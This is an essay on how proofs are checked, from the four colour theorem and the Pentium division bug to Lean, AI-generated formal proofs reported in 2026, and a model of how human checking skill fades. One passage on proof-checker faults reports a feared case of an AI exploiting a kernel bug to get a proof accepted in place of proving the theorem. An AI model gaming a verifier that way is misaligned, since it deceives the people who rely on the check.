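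Repeating a calculation had already prevented one false proof. In 1971 Yoshio Shimamoto, who ran the computer centre at Brookhaven National Laboratory, showed that the four colour theorem would follow if one configuration, the "horseshoe", was reducible in a certain way. Heinrich Heesch, who had studied such configurations for decades, recognised the horseshoe from a list of those recorded as reducible in that way. Shimamoto still asked for the calculation to be repeated. After 26 hours the computer showed that the horseshoe was not reducible in that way.

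In 2004 the French computer scientist Georges Gonthier completed a version of the Robertson proof in Coq, a proof assistant (software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language). His version was about 60,000 lines long. Gonthier's check covered both the computer calculations and the reasoning that connected them, which earlier programs had not done.

### Tymoczko's objection

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the Appel and Haken proof meant changing what counts as a proof. Traditionally, a person can read a proof through and see that each step follows. Nobody can do this with the reducibility calculations. People believe the results because experience has led them to trust the computer, much as a physicist trusts an instrument.

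Tymoczko compared the computer to Simon, an imaginary Martian genius. Simon proves many theorems in the ordinary way, then starts announcing results whose proofs are too long for anyone else to read. Simon's colleagues come to accept "Simon says" as a step in their own proofs. An appeal to a computer has the same form, and is better only if there is evidence that computers are reliable.

One defense of computer-assisted proofs is that mathematicians already relied on proofs that hardly anyone could check. In 1968 Oystein Ore and Joel Stemple proved the four-color theorem for maps with up to 40 countries. The proof had so many special cases that they could not publish the details and left them in a library at Yale. Frederick Almgren's proof of a theorem about soap-film-like surfaces was 1,728 pages long in preprint. Most people who cite such results trust the author and a few readers.

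Another argument is that people are less reliable than computers at this kind of work. Ted Swart, who had worked on the problem with Allaire, pointed out that people get tired and their attention wanders. The formal argument in the Robertson proof is about 13,000 lines long. If a reader misjudges one line in 10,000, the chance of checking it all without a mistake is 0.9999¹³⁰⁰⁰, or about 27%. Thomas concedes that nobody has proved the hardware infallible. But a computer error would escape notice only if it appeared in the same way on every machine and with every program, and Thomas considers this far less likely than a human error in the same amount of checking.

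These replies are consistent with Tymoczko's claim that the evidence is partly empirical, but they show that the same is true of long proofs checked by hand, where the evidence is often worse. Secco and Pereira (2017) relate the dispute to Wittgenstein's distinction between proofs and experiments and conclude that some of the supposed problems disappear on closer examination.

The mathematician Ian Stewart objected that the proof did not explain why the theorem is true, and this complaint is harder to answer. Someone who understands why a result holds is more likely to notice when a related claim is wrong, but a computer's confirmation of thousands of cases adds little of that understanding.

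### Twelve referees and the Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. That arrangement fills π/√18, or about 74%, of the space. Around 1990 Wu-Yi Hsiang announced a proof, and Thomas Hales published counterexamples to its claims. In 1998 Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced their own proof, which combined a long text with three large bodies of computer code.

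The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees to check the proof of the Kepler conjecture. Hales (2024) recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that they worked for years, until they "became exhausted and quit". Jeffrey Lagarias wrote in his description of the review that the nature of the proof "makes it hard for humans to check every step reliably". The referees examined many specific claims in detail and found them essentially correct every time. They were strongly convinced that the approach was right but did not certify the whole proof, which appeared in full in 2006.

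Checking a sample of a proof's claims can show that errors are rare, but it can't rule them out, and a single error may invalidate the result. Suppose that a proof depends on 1,000 separate claims and the referees check 300 at random without finding an error. If 1% of such claims were wrong, the referees would still have about a 5% chance of finding no errors among the 300. They can therefore be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%, but the other 700 claims could still contain several errors.

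The editors of the *Annals* announced that they might not check the computer part of computer-assisted proofs line by line, but would examine how the authors had guarded against errors. They do not seem to have applied the same standard to every proof. *Machine-Assisted Proofs (ICM 2018 Panel)* (2018) notes that the journal treated two such proofs differently and published one much faster.

The delay frustrated Hales, and in 2003 he announced Flyspeck, a project to have proof assistants check the entire proof. An international team finished it in 2014, after about 20 years of combined work. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) describes the aim as checking every inference back to the axioms of mathematics. The proof scripts run to about half a million lines. At least three groups repeated the verification, and Mark Adams transferred the main part to a different proof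 assistant, which confirmed it.

*A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) reports that the team corrected hundreds of small errors while formalizing the proof. The most significant was in the "main estimate", technically the most difficult part of the original text. This estimate was part of the human argument, and twelve specialists had apparently missed the error in years of refereeing. The error could be repaired, so the referees were right about the theorem and the general approach.

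The team rewrote the proof to make it easier to formalise, so they do not claim to have verified the original text or code. The theorem is secure, but we do not know how many errors a complete check of the 1998 programs would find.

### The Pentium that could not divide

Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, was using several personal computers to study twin primes, pairs of prime numbers that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. His program added up their reciprocals, 1/11 + 1/13 and so on. It also counted all the primes it found, so that he could check the totals against published counts. In June 1994 his count of the primes below 20 trillion did not match the published figure.

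Nicely (2011), in *Pentium FDIV flaw*, describes searching some 3,000 lines of code for the cause and finding that the compiler, the software that translates a program into machine instructions, was producing faulty output. The compiler error was real, and for some time Nicely believed it explained everything. But in October, after the compiler problem had been dealt with, the sum of reciprocals from a computer with Intel's new Pentium chip differed from the sum on an older 486.

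By repeatedly dividing the range and comparing the results, Nicely traced the difference to one pair of primes, 824,633,702,441 and 824,633,702,443. Forty halvings are enough to narrow a range of a trillion numbers to a single one. Nicely then ruled out other causes:

| Possible cause | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The compiler | Repeat the division in another language and in a spreadsheet | Still wrong |
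| The circuit board or a single bad chip | Use a Pentium computer with another maker's board | Still wrong |
| The connection that carries data inside the computer | Use a 486 with the same type of connection | Correct |
| The Pentium's arithmetic unit | Switch the unit off | Correct |

The most striking example came from another user, Tim Coe. The correct value of 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 is 1.33382045, but a faulty Pentium gave 1.33373907. Rounding the numbers to 4.2 ÷ 3.1 gives about 1.35, which makes either answer look reasonable. Multiplying back settles the matter:

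3,145,727 × 1.33382045 ≈ 4,195,835

3,145,727 × 1.33373907 ≈ 4,195,579

The second product is 256 too small. This check works even on the faulty chip, because the fault affected division and not multiplication.

The Pentium looked up values in a table as it divided, and five entries were missing. Intel blamed an error in a script, but *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) disputes this, based on an examination of the chip's circuits. Intel estimated that about one in nine billion random divisions would give a wrong result. There are about 1.87 billion pairs of twin primes below a trillion, so Nicely's program had to calculate about 3.7 billion reciprocals in that range. If these behaved like random divisions, the chance of at least one error was about one in three. Someone who does a thousand divisions a day would wait more than 20,000 years, on average, for an error.

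Nicely had built in a second check that should have exposed the fault using only the Pentium. His program calculated every reciprocal twice, once with the chip's ordinary arithmetic and once to many more digits with software that worked mainly with whole numbers. But that software still relied slightly on the chip's ordinary arithmetic, so the faulty divider made its results wrong too. The difference between the two sums was small enough to be normal rounding error, and Nicely needed a different chip to find the fault.

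Intel told Nicely in November that it had already noticed the problem in its own tests. It eventually replaced the chips at a cost of $475 million. Nicely thought the danger to ordinary users was small, and that a wrong result on a Pentium was at least 1,000 times more likely to come from software than from the chip. He advised doing critical work twice, preferably with different processors, operating systems and programs.

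### Wrong determinants

*Misfortunes of a mathematicians' trio using Computer Algebra Systems* (Durán, Pérez and Varona, 2013) describes how a software fault misled the three Spanish mathematicians who wrote it. They were trying to extend Samuel Karlin and Gábor Szegő's 1961 theorem that certain determinants are always positive. A determinant is a single number calculated from a square table of numbers. One negative value would disprove their conjecture, so they used software to search for one. They used only whole numbers, which ruled out rounding errors.

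One of the mathematicians found several negative values with Mathematica, a widely used program for symbolic calculation. Another, using a rival program called Maple, found that these supposed counterexamples were not real.

The disagreement between the programs showed that something was wrong, but not which program was wrong. The mathematicians first rechecked their own methods. Then Mathematica produced "counterexamples" to the 1961 theorem, which had already been proved, and gave different answers when they repeated the same calculation. Either result was good evidence that Mathematica was wrong. *Mathematical Logic in Computer Science* (2018) points out that users have little basis for settling such a dispute, because nobody has given them precise conditions under which the programs are guaranteed to be correct.

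To convince others, the three mathematicians built a simpler example, a 14-by-14 table of very large whole numbers. Mathematica computed its determinant twice, giving about −3.3 × 10⁹⁷⁶⁸ and then −8.2 × 10⁹⁷⁶⁸. Maple and a third program, Sage, both gave 1.95 × 10⁹⁷⁶². The mathematicians needed to know only the sign, which Mathematica got wrong both times, and its answers were also more than a million times too large.

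This example can also be checked without calculating with huge numbers. The table was made by taking numbers between −99 and 99, multiplying each column by a power of ten, and adding a comparatively tiny number to each entry. Multiplying a column by a number multiplies the determinant by the same number. The powers of ten multiply to 10⁹⁷³³, so the table's determinant must be extremely close to 10⁹⁷³³ times the determinant of the original small numbers, and must have the same sign. A person could work out the smaller determinant by hand with roughly 900 multiplications, although the numbers would become long.

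The determinants in the original research had no such convenient structure. There, comparing programs was much more practical than checking by hand.

The fault had been present since Mathematica 8 came out in November 2010. Durán and colleagues reported it almost three years later, and nobody knows how many wrong determinants other users had accepted by then. The team found it partly by luck, because two members happened to prefer different software. If all three had used Mathematica, they might have abandoned a true conjecture.

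### Lost skill or proofs too long to check?

The main obstacle to checking the famous proofs was their length. The mathematicians who declined to check a ring of 14 countries by hand knew how to check a ring of six. Robertson and colleagues estimated that a person could verify the unavoidability part of their proof in a few months, but Thomas admitted that they lacked the persistence to do it. The Kepler referees were exhausted, but nothing suggests that they were unable to follow the individual steps.

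Software had also done little to erode most mathematicians' skills, because it had little opportunity to. As recently as 2018, *Mathematical Logic in Computer Science* described many pure mathematicians as indifferent or even resistant to using computers in their work for anything beyond routine tasks such as email, web searches and typesetting. People who construct and read proofs without software are practising the skill they need to check them.

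Some specialised judgement may nevertheless be disappearing. Heesch could look at a configuration and say whether it was reducible, and he was right at least 80% of the time. He probably acquired this ability through years of work on individual configurations, some 500 of which had been checked by the late 1940s, at about one a day. Someone who gets the answer from a computer has much less reason to develop it. Accuracy of 80% is far too low for a proof, but it could be enough to make an expert suspicious when a program reports a long series of unlikely results.

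This would be missed learning rather than skill loss, and there is no direct evidence for either. The discoveries of Nicely and the Spanish trio show that some experts could catch tool errors, but we hear only about the cases where somebody succeeded. Referees' reports are usually confidential, and journals do not record which errors their referees missed. Nobody seems to have given mathematicians from different generations the same set of proofs, some sound and some with deliberate errors, and compared how many errors they found and how many sound proofs they rejected. Computers have produced proofs too long for anyone to read, but without such a test we cannot tell whether mathematicians have become worse at reading shorter ones.

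## What must people still check when software verifies an AI's proof?

When a proof assistant accepts a proof, people still have to check that the theorem is the one they meant, that the definitions and axioms behind it are sound, and that the checking software works. They can do this without reading the proof, which matters because AI now writes formal proofs faster than anyone can read them. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 person-years of work. Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that in September 2026 Anthropic's AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days.

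### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is the proof assistant that mathematicians use most. An author writes the definitions, the statement of the theorem and the proof in Lean's language, with as much help from software as the author likes. Lean converts the proof into elementary steps and passes them to a small program called the kernel, which checks that each step follows from fixed rules.

A proof that 2 + 2 = 4 gives an idea of how small the steps are. Lean builds the natural numbers from 0 by repeatedly adding one, and defines addition with two rules:

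n + 0 = n

n + (m + 1) = (n + m) + 1

Applying the second rule twice and then the first gives 2 + 2 = (2 + 1) + 1 = ((2 + 0) + 1) + 1 = (2 + 1) + 1. This is the second number after 2, which is 4. The proof of a deep theorem may need millions of such steps, but the kernel checks each one the same way, whether a person or an AI wrote the proof. Anyone who trusts the kernel can accept the conclusion without following the steps.

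Most authors also use Mathlib, a shared library with nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, which human experts check.

### A true statement with the wrong meaning

In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0. Lean defines a function p, "one less than", with p(0) = 0 and p(k + 1) = k, and uses it to define subtraction by n − 0 = n and n − (m + 1) = p(n − m). So 2 − 3 = p(2 − 2) = p(0) = 0. The same reasoning proves that n − (n + 1) = 0 for every natural number n, although in ordinary arithmetic the answer is −1.

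This is a convention, not a fault. A Lean function must return a value for every input, and no natural number is less than zero.

Suppose someone asks an AI to prove that a business can never make a loss. The AI writes the revenue r and the costs c as natural numbers and proves that r − c ≥ 0 for all r and c. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, because every natural number is at least zero. With revenue of 2 and costs of 3, Lean calculates r − c as 0. If the AI had used integers, which include negative numbers, the statement would have been false, so nobody could have proved it.

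Rechecking the proof would not reveal the problem, since every step is correct. A reader has to know Lean's convention or test the definition, for example by checking that subtracting a number and adding it back changes nothing. That test fails in Lean, where (2 − 3) + 3 = 3.

Other mistakes in a formal statement come to light when someone tries to prove it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which claims that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and any attempt to prove it will fail. This kind of mistake mostly wastes time, but a mistake that makes a statement too weak can lead to a valid proof that doesn't establish the intended result.

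### Definitions, axioms and the checker

A short statement can depend on many definitions. When Buzzard wrote the post, a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom had also announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. That theorem's meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard knew of nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the "sporadic" groups, the exceptional ones on the list.

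Buzzard thinks by far the best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. If a definition described the wrong group, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the claim that the list is complete would be false. But the proof might not rule out a definition that is too broad, because the list would then include too much and the claim could still be true.

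Axioms need a separate check because the kernel accepts them without proof. An author could declare the desired theorem as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, and ordinary proofs use only three standard ones. Hales addresses whether Lean's foundations are sound by citing a 1997 paper by B. Werner. It shows that a system closely related to Lean's can be translated into set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, if some axioms about very large infinite sets are added.

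The kernel could also have a fault that lets a false proof through. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports that the number of faults found in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers spiked briefly in 2026 because AI had become very good at finding them. Some people feared that an AI might exploit such a fault instead of doing the mathematics, but Breitner had not seen an AI agent try this unless asked to.

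Lean's developers recommend running a proof through several checkers by different authors, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. This doesn't help if the mistake is in Lean's logic, which they all use. Breitner therefore created con-leche, a checker with a proof, based on set theory, that it cannot accept a false theorem.

Checking a very large proof also takes a powerful computer. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but his own machine ran out of memory. Anthropic then lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Nothing suggests that the loan affected the result, but a check run on Anthropic's computer is not fully independent.

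### Who checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis?

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. It is the conjecture that the Riemann zeta function equals zero only at inputs with a real part of ½, apart from the well-understood zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on.

Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, described adding the formal statement to Mathlib more than a year before anyone had a proof, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit the proof. The statement excludes the input 1, where the zeta function has no value in ordinary mathematics but Lean has to assign one.

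On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude, the company's AI. It consisted of 175,187 files with about 17 million lines of Lean. Mathematicians and programmers quickly ran four kinds of check:

| Check | Problem it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Compile all the files | Missing or broken code |
| List the axioms | Hidden assumptions |
| Compare the theorem with a trusted formal statement | A proof of a different theorem |
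| Run several proof checkers | A faulty step, or a fault in one checker |

By the evening of the release, Andrew Sutherland of MIT had compiled every file and found only the three standard axioms (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Lean's kernel and three other checkers had accepted the proof, and one tool had confirmed that the theorems matched the intended statements.

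The next day, the people who develop Lean and Mathlib certified the proof. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same proof file. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem was exactly the one stated in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted. The certificate covers only the Riemann hypothesis, although Alpöge's files also contain a proof of the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function.

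Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked both results. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) explains why the five main theorems mean what they should. By 21 November, Rubinstein had compiled the files, listed the axioms and run Lean's kernel and one independently written checker without finding an error.

Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic then used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines and published the new version on 25 November. The five theorems stayed the same. Rubinstein checked this version too. Six checkers accepted it, two of them versions of Lean's own kernel, and the statements again matched.

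Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so one company's AI helped both to find the proof and to test it. The verdicts came from ordinary checking programs, which anyone can run without AI. The overlap would be a serious weakness if Claude had judged the proof itself. Results from dozens of other people make it very unlikely that a check was misreported.

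None of these checks required anyone to understand the proof. At ten seconds a line, someone working 40 hours a week would need more than 22 years to read 17 million lines. Reading the short version would take about five weeks, and following the ideas would take far longer. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the proof with help from three AI systems. The 265-page draft of 22 November still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright.

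### A proof that experts also read

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture implies that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof from its research system, which used an unreleased Anthropic model. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the system had a complete proof on the third day, and that the proof-checking software Lean accepted it.

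Four researchers who had settled a special case of the question in August then read the proof, sent comments and wrote a shorter account for other experts. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) did not yet understand the result himself, but he believed it because Lean had certified it and human experts had gone over it and understood it.

Lean's certificate is much better evidence than a human check that no step is wrong, because a reader can overlook a mistake. But the four readers could also compare the theorem with the question they had been working on and identify the ideas that made the proof work. Other mathematicians can use those ideas, but a certificate gives them only the result.

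Such understanding had not kept up with the number of new proofs. A month earlier, OpenAI had released hundreds of AI-written results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Aaronson wrote the next day in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that some results had Lean certificates but that hardly any human seemed to have understood any of the proofs. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards that conjecture for years, found the text so unclear that it read like the work of "someone who's on psychedelics".

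### The Yang–Mills committee

OpenAI also had a formal proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. OpenAI approached a group of experts, and a committee of five examined the work. Its chairman, David Gross, had shared a Nobel Prize for research on the strong force. Another member, Arthur Jaffe, had co-written the official description of the Yang–Mills prize problem.

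The committee concentrated on whether the Lean definitions and statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, concluded that this was the hard part, since a computer can determine whether the formal proof is valid. They found that the theorem OpenAI offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which OpenAI's work passed.

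A much simpler case shows how a theorem can be too weak. Suppose you want to prove that 2 exists, and you write the theorem as "some natural number has a square less than 5." Someone could prove this using 0. If you also require the number to be greater than 1, only 2 works. To add the right condition, you need to know what else could satisfy the original statement.

The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis needed no such repair, because experts had agreed on it beforehand. For Yang–Mills theory, the company making the claim also supplied the formal statement used to test it. Douglas and colleagues also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction, another problem that a proof checker cannot detect.

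Some people objected to the committee withholding OpenAI's files while it checked them. The committee released the remaining files on 25 November, marked as unassessed. It still thought a short, fixed delay would be useful so that results could appear with an account of what they establish.

### How often are formal statements wrong?

There seems to be no reliable estimate of how often formal statements of research-level theorems are wrong. The closest figure comes from OpenAI's October release. According to Xena, for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper.

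That is 13% of the theorems, but it is not an error rate, because OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main results, and the theorems in those files may be exactly what their authors intended. Still, a reader who sees Lean code with a paper could easily assume that a computer has checked the paper's main result.

The other 252 may also include statements that are subtly wrong. When Buzzard wrote in November, nobody had systematically tested many of them, though he had no reason to expect failures. Researchers could estimate the error rate by having several experts independently compare a random sample of formal statements with the papers. They could also plant altered statements in the sample to find out how many the experts miss.

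### Asking authors to explain their proofs

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027. In *Explaining the New Policies*, its program committee argues that AI makes it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding the problem, the area or the reasons for studying it. STOC had received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years and expected between 1,200 and 1,600 for 2027. The committee expected many of them to be mediocre, and it expected talks by speakers who could not answer basic questions about their own papers.

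Each author may now submit at most five papers, with names attached, and the conference makes the papers public. Authors and reviewers may use AI but have to disclose it.

Authors must also send a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one of them explains the main ideas and difficulties of the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require the speaker to be visible and not generated by AI. STOC treats a paper without a video as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

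The video is a reasonable test of whether an author can explain a paper, but a weak test of whether they could find an error in it. Nobody asks the speaker questions, and an AI can help prepare the slides. *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two computer scientists, expects the rule to discourage people from generating papers with a few prompts. But it warns that judging papers by their videos could hurt authors who are not native English speakers.

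A group of theory faculty has proposed similar changes to hiring. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, quotes their advice that departments consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, along with any number of earlier ones. The group also advises departments to test candidates' understanding of those works more thoroughly than before, for example with a blackboard talk. A talk should be harder to pass with a memorised explanation than STOC's video, because listeners can interrupt to ask why a condition is necessary.

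Fortnow supports the proposal but asks why it took AI to make departments value quality over quantity. He also suggests that an AI could interview candidates about their research, though he suspects departments would be uneasy about it.

### Does anyone still need to check proofs line by line?

Computational Complexity's *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025) predicted that proof assistants would let referees spend less time checking proofs and more time deciding whether a result merits publication. Some mathematicians now use AI and Lean to check their own work. Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) gives instructions that anyone with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow to verify a paper.

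There is good evidence that software checks proofs line by line better than people do. Twelve referees spent years on the Kepler proof and apparently missed an error that Hales's team found when formalising it. Three papers in OpenAI's October release were retracted because of a sign error, and none had come with Lean code. However, more than half of the papers in that release had no Lean code, so line-by-line reading is still useful where no formal proof exists.

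The argument for keeping the skill is that people learn what a theorem means by trying to prove it. Someone who has struggled to prove a theorem knows which conditions it needs and which weaker claims are easy to mistake for it. The Yang–Mills committee needed this kind of knowledge to see that OpenAI's theorem was too weak. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) is optimistic about AI but warns that formalising everything as quickly as possible could do lasting damage.

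There is a strong case for replacing line-by-line checking with software when a formal proof exists and experts have agreed on its statement. It is less clear whether people can learn to judge statements without practice in proving theorems. Nobody seems to have tested this. Practice alone may not be enough, since engineering students who had learned to calculate forces often could not sketch what the answer should look like. Mathematicians might learn some of this judgement by writing definitions and looking for cases where they fail. The members of the Yang–Mills committee learned their subject long before AI could prove theorems in it, so their success doesn't show whether someone who has always had AI to find proofs would notice that a theorem is too weak.

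## How much checking skill should be kept, and how?

How much checking skill an organisation needs depends on what would happen if its software failed. If a second, independent check would find the errors, or the work could safely wait, the organisation may need very little. Otherwise its people need enough skill to find the errors on their own until help arrives.

### When a skill can go

Schools once taught pupils to work out square roots by hand. Someone who has forgotten the method can still check a calculator's answer by squaring it. If the calculator gives 1.414 for the square root of 2, then 1.414 × 1.414 ≈ 1.999, which is close enough. Most people no longer need to work out square roots by hand and can lose that skill without losing the ability to check, but radiologists have no similar shortcut for checking a tool's reading of a scan.

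Keeping a skill takes time because people work more slowly by hand. A screening programme that had its radiologists read everything unaided for practice would lose most of the time that AI saves.

The same money may also provide more protection if spent on other safeguards. Gan and Gan note that an organisation could use a second checking tool, postpone the decision, suspend the service or bring in outside experts. A screening programme can hold its mammograms for a day while the software is down, though an airline crew cannot pause a flight. A second program was enough to expose Mathematica's wrong determinants. But a second tool helps little if it makes the same mistakes as the first, and an organisation will postpone a decision only if it knows that something is wrong.

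### How people and software add up

Gan and Gan built a mathematical model of this choice. It treats people and software as separate sources of evidence about whether a piece of work contains a particular error, and measures each source by the square of d′, the measure of how well someone separates faulty from sound cases:

total d′² = baseline evidence + human skill + checker's contribution

The baseline is what people without special training would detect. The model squares d′ because independent pieces of evidence combine like repeated measurements. Averaging four equally good measurements halves the random error, which doubles d′ and quadruples d′². Each additional measurement therefore adds the same amount to d′² but adds less to d′ than the one before.

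In one of their examples, the baseline contributes 0.25 to d′², human skill contributes 2.46 and the checker contributes 6.25. Without the checker, d′² is 2.71 and d′ is about 1.65, so people who wrongly flag 5% of sound cases find half of the errors. With the checker, d′² is 8.96 and d′ is 2.99, and they find 91.1% of the errors at the same rate of false flags.

The better the checker, the less an extra unit of human skill adds while it works. The formula gives these results at the same false-alarm rate:

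| Checker's contribution to d′² | Errors found with skill of 2.46 | Errors found with skill of 3.46 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no checker) | 50% | 61% | 11 points |
| 2.25 | 72% | 79% | 7 points |
| 6.25 | 91% | 93% | 2 points |
| 16 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0.1 points |

An extra unit of checking skill takes the same training and practice whichever checker the organisation has. It is still valuable when the checker fails, but if failures are uncommon, it may not justify that effort. An organisation with a better checker therefore keeps less skill, even if it foresees that skill will fade and bears all the harm from the errors it misses.

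### A better checker and a weaker reserve

Gan and Gan illustrated the effect by simulating three organisations that differ only in their checkers. In each, the checker stops working after a long period without failures.

| Checker | Human skill kept | Errors found while it works | Errors found when it first fails | Errors found ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less informative | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
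| Intermediate | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| More informative | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These percentages come from the model, and nobody has measured them in a real organisation. The organisation with the best checker gives up routine practice and keeps only a little training. When the checker fails, its staff do little better than untrained people, who would find about 13% of errors. The organisation then starts training at once and has nearly caught up after ten periods, so most of the danger comes soon after the failure.

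This may still be a sensible choice. Over a long simulated history that includes failures, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the least informative checker, and its costs are lower. During failures, however, it misses 41.3% of errors, compared with 23.0% for the other organisation. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether one cares about average performance or performance during failures.

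An organisation that cares about the worst days could set a minimum, such as enough skill to find at least half of the errors whenever the checker fails. This would raise the third organisation's costs by about 15%, while the other two already keep enough skill. A regulator has more reason to set such a minimum if customers or the public suffer most of the harm. With the intermediate checker, an organisation that bears only 30% of the harm keeps only enough skill to find 23% of errors when the checker fails, instead of 50%.

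A quicker remedy is to accept more false alarms during a failure. If the third organisation accepts a false-alarm rate of 20% instead of 5%, it finds 50.6% of errors at the start instead of 21.5%. This requires no extra skill, but somebody has to investigate the additional alarms.

### Which assumptions matter

Gan and Gan chose the parameters for illustration and did not estimate them from any profession. Skill fades by 15% a period, which could be a week or a year. The checker is down 20% of the time, usually for several periods in a row, and contributes nothing while it is down. If it were down just as often but for only one period at a time, training that began after a failure would usually come too late to help with it.

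The contributions to d′² add up only if people and software make their mistakes independently. Radiologists and their software tend to miss the same tumours, so together they find fewer cancers than the formula predicts. Some tools also make expertise more valuable, for example by producing results that only an expert can interpret, so a better tool could be a reason to keep more skill. Even if the model's assumptions hold, the argument can fail when an organisation tolerates very few false alarms and its checker finds fewer than half of the errors.

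The model's most important assumption is that everyone knows when the checker has failed. In many of the cases from radiology, accounting and engineering, the software seemed to be working. The model also leaves out automation bias. It assumes that people who lose the checker's help still do as well as they can alone, but mammogram readers did worse with misleading output than with no output.

The model therefore gives a good reason to expect that better tools can weaken the reserve, but its percentages don't indicate by how much. Gan and Gan say that researchers still need to measure how checking skill changes over the long run.

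### The skill needed to find 90% of errors

The same formula can turn a target into a required level of skill. Suppose an organisation wants its people to find 90% of errors without the checker, at a false-alarm rate of 5%:

d′ = z(0.90) − z(0.05) = 1.2816 + 1.6449 ≈ 2.926

d′² = 2.926² ≈ 8.56

Subtracting the baseline of 0.25 leaves a required skill of 8.31. The organisation with the intermediate checker has a skill of 2.46, so it would need about 3.4 times as much to find nine in ten errors instead of half.

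It could also reach the target by accepting a false-alarm rate of 20%, which would reduce the required skill to 4.26, or by adding a second checker that keeps working when the first one fails. The second checker would need a d′² of 5.85, the difference between the required 8.56 and the 2.71 that the staff provide, and its errors would have to be independent of theirs.

A test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases can show whether an organisation is close to the target, because it can distinguish a d′² of 2.71 from one of 8.56. It could not reliably detect a 15% loss of skill in one period, which would lower d′² by only 0.37. Adding sound cases would help, because most of the uncertainty at a low false-alarm rate comes from the sound cases.

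### A reserve that lasts until help arrives

An organisation that starts training only when its checker fails must rely on fading skill until the training takes effect. In another example from Gan and Gan, people lose 10% of their skill each period, and new training first takes effect four periods after the failure begins. Before then, the organisation has to make four decisions, each requiring a skill level of 1.

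| Decision | Starting with 1 | Starting with 1.372 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.000 | 1.372 |
| Second | 0.900 | 1.235 |
| Third | 0.810 | 1.111 |
| Fourth | 0.729 | 1.000 |

An organisation that starts with exactly the required skill will have too little by the second decision. To still have enough at the fourth, it has to start with 1/0.9³ ≈ 1.372 times the minimum, or about 37% more.

To meet the 90% target, the organisation would therefore need a starting skill of about 11.4 (8.31 × 1.372). If it started with only 8.31, its people would be finding about 81% of errors by the fourth decision.

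The reserve can be smaller if the failure ends sooner, if trainees are already close to qualifying, or if people regain skill by checking without the tool, which the calculation leaves out. The Finnish accountants relearned their task by doing it, but they were still improving about two years after losing their program.

### Minimum practice for reactor operators and pilots

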